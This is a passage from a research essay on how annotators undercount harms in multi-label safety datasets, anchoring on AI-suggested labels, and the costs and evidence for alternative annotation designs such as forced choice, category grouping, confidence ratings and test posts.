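Asking a model the same question several times is also less useful than asking several people. Langner and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 three times on each text and took a majority vote. They measured agreement between runs and between their two human annotators, counting only labels that at least one of the two being compared had marked. Out of a maximum of 1, the runs scored 0.925 on average and the human annotators scored 0.791. If a model misses a harm in one run, it will probably miss it in the others too. If the runs were identical, the vote wouldn't recover any missed harms, whereas a vote among independent annotators can.

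Models trained on check-all-that-apply labels can also learn the human annotators' omissions. When such a model misses a second harm, the original cause may be human satisficing.

### People who review AI suggestions

Many projects have a model suggest labels and people check them, which lets a reviewer satisfice by accepting whatever is already there.

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to enter the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect. If reviewers using a harm-labelling tool have to justify each change, they will probably make fewer changes, both good and bad.

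The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, this made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the next seven, so a reviewer who has seen a model fail may not become more careful. General attitudes to AI mattered more, and participants with favourable views missed more errors. More than half of the sample had not taken the earlier survey on AI. These participants performed about the same as those with favourable views, and they are probably the most typical of the reviewers that a project would recruit online.

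The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether seeing a suggestion made people less accurate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a group. In that study, 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston, a multi-label task that wasn't about harm. For New York, annotators chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of labels suggested by an AI model, with or without a note about the list's origin, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted.

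The researchers then measured the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that at least three of five annotators also chose. This share was 40% when annotators did not see the suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented them. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. This is a strong anchoring effect, in which people's answers move towards the one they saw first.

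Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. Annotators failed about 12% of the simple comprehension checks, with no significant difference between groups. Those with suggestions also spent longer on each excerpt, though partly because they had to rate the suggestions. Many of the themes were open to interpretation, and people who were unsure may have accepted a plausible suggestion. Anchoring could be weaker for clear cases such as a published home address.

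Langner and colleagues saw much less anchoring. Their two annotators first corrected the model's labels on 40 texts, and agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. When the annotators worked without seeing the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing them. But with two annotators and so few texts, the comparison is weak evidence against the larger experiment.

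Anchoring also makes the model look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the labels of people who had worked alone, its average F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed how often annotators found some themes. Annotators without suggestions found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while those with suggestions found 19. A developer who estimated the frequency of a harm from model labels that people had reviewed could get a similarly skewed result.

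Anchoring on AI answers may have affected even SATA-BENCH. The reviewers who corrected its answer key saw four anonymous AI answers to each question, from models related to some of the models tested. They were instructed to try the question first, but nothing suggests that the form enforced this. If the reviewers were anchored, the published scores of those tested models are somewhat too high.

### How an omitted harm passes through review

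Schroeder and colleagues mainly show that people accept labels that a model suggests. To correct undercounting, people would have to add labels that the model left out, which I expect to be harder than correcting visible errors. In the emissions experiment, every error was a figure on the screen that the reviewer could compare with the table, but when a model omits a harm, the reviewer has no label to check.

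If a model labels the example post only as violence, a reviewer who checks only that label will confirm it. To find the insult and the address, the reviewer would have to check the other categories as if the model had suggested nothing, which removes most of the time saved by using the model.

Let m be the share of harms that the model misses, and a the share of those that the reviewer adds. If the reviewer accepts every correct suggestion, the miss rate after review is:

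m × (1 − a)

Suppose the model misses 30 of 100 harms, so its true recall is 70% in every row. The last column shows the recall the developer would calculate by treating the reviewed labels as correct.

| Share of omitted harms the reviewer adds | Miss rate after review | Measured recall of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 80% |
| 10% | 27% | 96% |
| 0% | 30% | 100% |

If a reviewer adds none of the harms that a model omitted, the model will appear to have missed nothing. No experiment seems to have measured what share of omitted harms reviewers add. Researchers could measure it by removing correct labels from a model's suggestions and counting how many the reviewers restore.

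One alternative is to have people label first. For *WhoSaidIt*, a dataset about what short sentences reveal about their speakers, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge each sentence before anyone considered the model's output. They then used disagreements between people and models to choose which sentences to review again. With harm labels, this would flag an address that only the model or only the person found. Nobody would check an address that both missed, because it would look like agreement.

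## Annotation designs that reduce the biases

Most designs that get annotators to look for a second or third harm also take more of their time. Suppose an annotator needs 15 seconds to read a post, 5 seconds to mark a check-all list of 14 categories, and 2.5 seconds for each yes/no answer. One post then takes 20 seconds in the check-all format and 50 seconds in the forced-choice format. These times are invented, but Smyth and colleagues found the same ratio in their web surveys. Much of the evidence on designs comes from labelling videos, sounds and texts about vaccines, so applying it to harm labels is again a prediction.

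### Forced choice with specific answers

Forced choice is meant to reduce undercounting, but its main risk is acquiescence. Naming the harm in each answer, with "contains a threat" and "contains no threat" instead of "yes" and "no", may reduce that risk. Lau and Kennedy worded their survey answers similarly, but nobody seems to have tested such wording on harm labels.

In their 2026 slides, Eckman and colleagues advise against questions that ask about two things at once. The category "Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement" covers three. Splitting it would make the answers clearer but add two questions to every post. Examples in the instructions can also cause omissions. According to the 2024 paper by Eckman and colleagues, people answering surveys tend to leave out less common items if the examples include only common ones. Annotators might therefore miss leaked medical records if a privacy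 question mentions only addresses and phone numbers.

Forced choice, which requires a yes or no answer to every question, did worse than tick boxes when *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) compared them directly. Paid crowdworkers identified household activities in videos about 30 seconds long. On 100 videos, workers found 63.3% of the known activities with tick boxes and 55.7% with forced choice. Forced choice also lowered precision from 88.8% to 84.6% and raised the time per video from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes. Sigurdsson and colleagues conclude that workers were already trying hard and that the extra answers only confused them.

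This result counts against the assumption that forced choice always recovers missed labels, but it isn't conclusive. The 100 videos probably contained about 370 known activities, so the gap in recall is roughly twice its standard error if the labels are independent. Labeling a video also relies more on memory than labeling a post that stays on the screen. The tick-box instructions included the sentence "If there is any doubt, check it anyway for good measure", which may have prevented some undercounting. Adding that sentence to a check-all list of harms would take almost no effort, but it would probably produce some false marks.

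### One category at a time

A project can also show each post once per category, so that the annotator looks only for threats, then only for privacy violations, and so on. With 14 categories, this takes 14 × 17.5 = 245 seconds per post, nearly five times as long as forced choice on one screen.

Sigurdsson and colleagues tested this approach on 140 videos. Workers who answered one question per viewing found 56.3% of the known activities, compared with 45.0% for those who saw all 52 questions at once. But their precision was lower (81.0% against 86.4%), and labelling a video took 8.61 minutes instead of 1.10. With one question per viewing, nearly every correct answer was "no". Workers said this worried them, and the researchers suspect it led to false yeses. In a version with three questions per viewing, they added questions with known "yes" answers so that about a third of the correct answers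 were "yes". Recall rose from 53.2% to 57.9%, and precision from 79.0% to 81.3%.

The alternative is to have different people each do a quick pass and keep every label that any of them marks. If they miss labels independently, the "any annotator" formula gives the combined recall, with the number of passes as the exponent.

In a later comparison, five quick passes with all 52 questions took 6.3 minutes per video and reached a recall of 85.3%. Asking the questions one at a time took 7.1 minutes and reached a recall of 66.7%, though its precision was slightly higher (83.0%, against 81.2% for the five passes).

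However, the formula overstates the gain because it assumes that misses are independent. Three quick passes reached a recall of 76.7%, and five reached 85.3%. With independent misses, five would have reached about 91%, so some activities were probably hard for everyone. Suppose a check-all pass for harm labels finds 60% of privacy violations. Two independent passes would find 84% in 40 seconds, but two annotators who both tend to stop after the threat would find fewer.

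Cartwright, Dove and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Multi-label Audio Annotation Tasks with Citizen Scientists*, compared single-pass, multi-pass and hybrid methods for labelling city noise, and their findings also support asking about several categories in one pass. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023), in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, report that the single pass in the 2019 study was up to nine times as fast when every label needed a value, but that volunteers marked fewer labels per recording.

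A single pass avoids the time spent replaying a video or recording, an advantage that may be smaller for text. Sigurdsson and colleagues found little difference between their question formats at equal cost for videos under 20 seconds. The same may be true of very short posts.

Repeated passes also need a rule for combining the answers. In *SONYC-UST-V2*, Cartwright, Cramer and colleagues (2020) counted a sound as present if any of three volunteers marked it, because this had raised recall without significantly lowering precision in the 2019 study. But on Stureborg and colleagues' vaccine texts, a majority vote gave a better F1 score than the "any annotator" rule for every interface. A likely reason is that annotators agree more easily on a car horn than on a concern about vaccines. If so, the "any annotator" rule would suit labels that are easy to agree on, such as home addresses, better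 than labels such as "Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice".

### A safe or unsafe question first

When most posts are harmless, annotators can save time by first judging whether a post is unsafe and choosing harm categories only if it is. Suppose one person makes the first judgment in 17.5 seconds, including reading time, and 10% of posts go to a second person, who completes the forced-choice form in 50 seconds. The average is then 22.5 seconds per post, less than half the time it would take to complete the forced-choice form for every post.

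If the same person does both steps, answering "unsafe" leads to 14 more questions and answering "safe" leads to none, so the annotator has an incentive to label unsafe posts "safe" (motivated misreporting). Giving the second step to someone else removes that incentive, although the second person also has to read the post. The 22.5 seconds already includes this reading time.

The two-step design can also add misses, because a post wrongly marked "safe" in the first step is never checked for any category. If the first person passes 10% of posts with a privacy violation as safe, and the second misses 20% of the violations in the remaining posts, together they miss 28%. Sending a random 2% of the "safe" posts to the second step would add about one second per post on average and would show how often the first step misses harmful posts.

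### Categories in groups

A less drastic filter asks about groups of categories. Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable Multi-label Annotation*, used this idea to label 200 kinds of object in 20,000 images. If a worker says there is no animal in a picture, the program fills in "no" for dogs, cats and rabbits. The program chooses the question that is expected to settle the most labels per second of human time. A group question settles its labels only when the answer is "no", so its expected yield is:

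labels settled = categories in the group × share of items with none of them

A question about a group of four harm categories settles an average of 3.6 labels if 90% of posts contain none of the four, but only 1.6 if 40% contain none. A single-category question always settles one. Group questions are therefore much more useful for ordinary posts than for a dataset that consists mostly of harmful ones.

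Deng and colleagues report that their method took up to six times less human time than asking about every object, with slightly better accuracy. But they simulated these savings from measured worker speeds and error rates, and an early version of the method had produced the reference labels. There is also much less time to save with a list of 14 harms than with a list of 200 objects. Group questions that need inference can also be slow. Workers took up to three times as long to answer a question about "school supplies" as one about a ball, and a question about "anything illegal" may be more like the one about school supplies.

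Stureborg and colleagues compared six ways of using label groups in an annotation interface, on a task much closer to harm labelling. Workers read passages from anti-vaccination websites and marked the concerns each raised, from a list of 5 headings and 19 narrower labels. Each interface had the same total budget. Three of the researchers had labelled the same 200 passages to provide reference labels.

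| What one worker saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All narrow labels in a flat list | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| All headings, with their labels underneath | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| A random fifth of the narrow labels | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| The narrow labels under one heading | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| One heading, then its labels after a "yes" | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| All headings first; labels only under headings that an earlier worker had marked | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

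Workers who saw every label at once marked an average of 0.9 labels per passage, while several workers who each covered part of the list marked 1.5 between them. Dividing the list raised recall but often lowered precision, as in the video experiment. Grouping related labels gave an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for random groups. Seeing similar labels together may help workers tell them apart. This is a reason to show hate speech and discrimination side by side in harm annotation, but doing so may also lead annotators to choose between them when both apply.

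The last interface had the best F1, mainly because it filtered out irrelevant passages. Filtering raised the share of labels that applied from 3% to 13%. On passages that workers labelled both with and without the filter, precision was about 7 points higher with it, and recall barely changed. Precision may have improved because people mark too many false positives when they rarely see a true case.

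The ranking is uncertain, though. The researchers ran the interfaces one after another instead of assigning workers at random, and the two interfaces that showed everything at once had only 7 and 10 workers. In a regression that adjusted for difficulty and the share of labels that applied, the last interface had no clear advantage over random groups. After a majority vote among three workers, the interfaces differed less, and showing the headings with all their labels did best, with an F1 of 0.70. Stureborg and colleagues left out a separate yes/no question for each label because it was too expensive, so their study can't show whether forced choice would have done better.

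### Random category order

Randomising the category order targets primacy, though it mainly spreads the missed labels more evenly across categories. Giving each annotator one fixed random order saves searching, but may lower recall as the order becomes familiar. In the 26-question version of the video task, workers who got the same questions for every video were faster than those whose questions changed (1.4 against 1.6 minutes per video), but had lower recall (55.2% against 62.0%). Familiar questions may have encouraged them to skim. This experiment changed the questions themselves, not only their order, so it doesn't show that reshuffling the categories for every post helps, though it gives a reason to test it.

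### "Unsure" answers and confidence ratings

An "Unsure" option is meant to reduce the doubtful yeses and noes that a forced choice can produce. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, showed 480 people images of numbers and asked them to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each of the ten digits. On a typical handwritten digit, about 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one option, compared with 42% on images generated by computer to be ambiguous. Annotators therefore seem to choose "Unsure" more often when an image is harder to classify. But they all used the same format, so the study doesn't show that this format gives better labels than a check-all list.

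Harm labels also need a different way of combining answers. Pavlovic and colleagues converted each annotator's answers into shares that add up to 1, which makes sense for an image of one digit. In the example post, though, an annotator who correctly answered "yes" to all three harms would give each only 1/3. A harm dataset could instead score each category separately, with 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "no", and average the scores across annotators. The 0.5 is a guess, but models in the digit study were about as accurate when "unsure" counted as a full "yes" in training as when it counted as half.

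Some annotators may choose "unsure" to avoid thinking. An alternative is to require a yes or no and also ask for a confidence rating. In *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (2022), Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues asked 300 people whether they heard a jackhammer in each of 20 short recordings. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first only answered yes or no, the second also rated their confidence, and the third also placed bets that revealed their confidence. The second and third groups gave better yes/no answers than the first.

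People in those groups could change their first answer while giving their confidence, so the gain may come from a second look. The median task time was 7.65 minutes with ratings, about 17% longer than the 6.53 minutes without them. Half of the recordings contained a jackhammer, whereas most harms are rare, so the benefit for harm labels could differ. Rating all 14 answers would be tedious, and asking for ratings only after a "yes" would discourage annotators from marking harms. Asking one confidence question per post, whatever the answers, would avoid both problems but give less information about each category.

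### Sessions, speed warnings and test posts

Shorter sessions are meant to reduce fatigue, but Beck and colleagues found only a small decline over a session. Shorter sessions also raise the cost of training unless the same people return, because ten minutes of training takes up a sixth of a one-hour session and a third of a half-hour one.

Speed warnings are meant for annotators who click through without reading. Eckman and colleagues cite survey research in which such warnings slowed people down without making them quit. But extra time doesn't guarantee better labels. In Sigurdsson and colleagues' video task, the time a worker spent had a correlation of 0.227 with recall and 0.036 with precision. They also asked workers to describe each video in about 20 words, to make them pay attention. This added 36 seconds per video, but recall was 53.2% with the description and 54.2% without it.

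Paradata such as the time spent on each screen may be more useful for choosing work to review than for rejecting it automatically. Recording mouse movements and other details also raises privacy concerns.

Test items can check annotators' answers directly. Stureborg and colleagues inserted checks with a probability of 5%, such as an instruction to choose the first option. They banned workers who failed and discarded the labels those workers had given since their last successful check. Such checks catch people who don't read at all, but someone who reads only until the first harm will still pass.

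Test posts meant to detect undercounting should contain several clear harms. If every annotator finds the first harm but only 70% keep looking after each one they find, everyone passes a test post with one harm, but about half fail a post with three. The tests should also include harmless posts, because if only misses count against annotators, marking every harm category is the safest strategy.

Strict screening can also change who does the labelling. Stureborg and colleagues began training 315 workers, of whom 157 contributed labels. Some of the others may have found no work left, but screening could still favour people who read in a particular way.

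### Consistency across equivalent questions

Test posts need known answers, whereas repeated or reworded posts only need someone to answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable judgments before combining or training on their answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers.) They propose several checks:

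- Repeat an item later to see whether the answer is stable.
- Reword an item without changing its meaning.
- Randomise the order to detect effects of position.
- Compare answers to different items about the same underlying value.

The rewording check was applied to PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. For prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, so inattention alone probably doesn't explain the differences. But these results come from only three pairs of prompts, and readers could disagree about whether the prompts in each pair are equally harmful.

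Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Consistency is also a poor test for undercounting, because an annotator who always marks the threat and ignores the address gives the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect people who interpret a category differently but apply their interpretation consistently.

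A better check for early stopping would be to show annotators the same post again with the category list reversed. Someone who stops after the first harm might mark only the threat one time and only the address the other, while a careful annotator would mark both each time. Researchers could also compare a check-all answer with the same annotator's later answer to a yes/no question about the address alone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items as an inexpensive first step. At 20 seconds per post, a 1,000-hour project would then label about 171,400 different posts instead of 180,000.

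### What 1,000 hours buys

The same assumptions give the number of posts that a project can label with each design:

| Design | Seconds per post | Posts in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check-all, one annotator | 20 | 180,000 |
| Safe/unsafe first, with 10% going to a second person | 22.5 | 160,000 |
| Check-all for every post, plus forced choice on a random tenth | 25 | 144,000 |
| Check-all, two annotators | 40 | 90,000 |
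| Forced choice, one annotator | 50 | 72,000 |
| One category at a time | 245 | About 14,700 |

Now suppose 3% of posts violate someone's privacy. Suppose also that check-all annotators miss 40% of the violations and make no false marks, while forced-choice annotators miss 10% but falsely mark 2% of the other posts. With the check-all budget, annotators correctly label 3,240 violations and miss 2,160. With the forced-choice budget, they correctly label 1,944, miss 216 and add about 1,400 false labels.

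The check-all list could therefore be the better choice for training data, especially if the misses are random enough to correct statistically. It would be a poor choice for a test set, because two in five violations would count as harmless. Forced choice would look much better for both uses if its false-mark rate were lower.

The mixed design offers a way to learn about the difference between the formats. It labels 144,000 posts on the check-all list and 14,400 of them again in the forced-choice format. The second set must be a random sample, and different people should label it so that nobody remembers an earlier answer. Suppose the privacy labels come out like this:

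| | Forced choice: "yes" | Forced choice: "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Check-all: marked | 250 | 38 |
| Check-all: blank | 182 | 13,930 |

Annotators marked 432 violations under forced choice and 288 with the check-all list, but the table doesn't show which format is more accurate. If experts confirm 150 of the 182 labels that appear only under forced choice, the check-all list missed many real violations, but if they confirm only 30, most of those extra labels are false.

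Experts could start with the 220 posts on which the formats disagree. But they also need to review a random sample of the 13,930 posts that both formats left blank, since both groups of annotators may have missed the same harms. If 0.5% of those posts contain a violation, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about five. With so few cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 160. Even with both sets of labels already collected, experts would have to review many more posts to estimate shared misses of a rare harm precisely.

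### An experiment for dataset builders

A dataset builder could compare the formats in a small experiment before spending the main budget. The simplest useful design would randomly assign annotators to one of four forms, each combining check-all or forced-choice questions with normal or reversed category order. Everyone would get the same definitions, pay and mix of posts, and three people would label each post on each form. A pilot should come first, to find instructions that annotators misunderstand.

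The builder might use 2,000 posts, including at least 100 with each harm of interest, many with several harms, and many with none. The annotation would take about 233 hours at the assumed speeds, not counting the experts' time.

Two or three experts should label every category on every post without seeing the annotators' answers. Checking only the categories that someone marked would not reveal those that every annotator missed. For the sound dataset, Cartwright and colleagues had team members check the categories that at least one volunteer had marked. One person then listened to all the recordings to catch sounds that the volunteers had overlooked.

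Experts will also disagree. The three researchers who labelled the vaccine passages initially disagreed about something in 45% of them. They recorded which labels they agreed on at once, which needed discussion, and which they never settled. Researchers running a harm experiment should keep the same record and report their results with and without the disputed labels.

The builder would then calculate the miss rate and the false-mark rate for each category and form. The false-mark rate is the share of judgments that mark the harm, counting only posts that don't contain it.

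With 100 posts that contain a harm, each format would have 600 judgments of whether that harm is present. If the judgments were independent, a difference between miss rates of 40% and 30% would be about 3.7 times its standard error. The ratio would be lower after accounting for the fact that each person judges several posts and each post is judged by several people. To detect early stopping, the builder should also compare posts with one harm to posts with several, and check whether reversing the list changes which harms annotators miss.

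A sample with many harmful posts makes misses easier to measure but may change how people work. In the vaccine study, workers were more precise when more of the labels shown to them were correct, so the false-mark rate in the experiment could be lower than in a project where nearly every post is harmless. Mixing the experimental posts into an ordinary stream of work would reduce this problem but would require labelling more posts.

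The builder should also compare the formats at equal cost. A project can collect 250 check-all forms for the price of 100 forced-choice forms, so the builder should compare one forced-choice form per post with two or three check-all forms, as well as with a single one. The choice then depends on how many false labels the builder would accept to avoid one miss. A builder who sets that number before seeing the results can't adjust it to favour a preferred format.

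The table below lists the designs, with costs per post based on the same assumptions:

| Design | Bias it targets | Evidence | Cost | Possible new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice with specific answers | Undercounting, acquiescence | More marks in surveys and on tweets; lower recall in the video test by Sigurdsson and colleagues | 50 seconds | False yeses, especially for rare harms |
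| One category at a time | Stopping early | Higher recall but lower precision on video | 245 seconds | False yeses after long runs of "no" |
| Two check-all passes, keeping any mark | Individual oversights | Repeated quick passes did best on video at equal cost | 40 seconds | False marks add up; shared misses remain |
| Safe/unsafe first | Wasted effort on harmless posts | Filtering raised precision for Stureborg and colleagues | 22.5 seconds if 10% go on | A wrong "safe" removes every category |
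| Related categories in groups | Confusion between categories | F1 of 0.50, against 0.34 for random groups | Depends on the number of groups | Choosing between harms that both apply |
| Group questions that fill in "no" | Wasted effort on absent categories | Up to six times less time in a simulation by Deng and colleagues | Low when harms are rare | One wrong "no" removes the whole group |
| Random category order | Primacy | Survey results and the early-stopping model | Small, or some searching if reshuffled | Different biases for different annotators |
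| "Unsure" answer | Forced guesses | More use on ambiguous digits in the study by Pavlovic and colleagues | Small | An easy way to avoid thinking |
| Confidence rating | Hasty yes/no answers | Better answers about jackhammers for Méndez Méndez and colleagues | About 17% more time | Fewer marks if only "yes" brings a rating |
| Shorter sessions | Fatigue | Small decline over a session for hate speech | More training per label | Less practice |
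| Speed warnings and paradata | Skipping and rushing | Warnings slowed survey respondents | Small | Penalising fast experts; loss of privacy |
| Test posts with several harms | Stopping early | Untested on harm labels | About 5% more posts | Marking too much to be safe |
| Repeated or reworded posts | Unstable answers | Large differences in harm ratings found by Ghafouri and colleagues | About 5% more posts | Consistent omissions pass |
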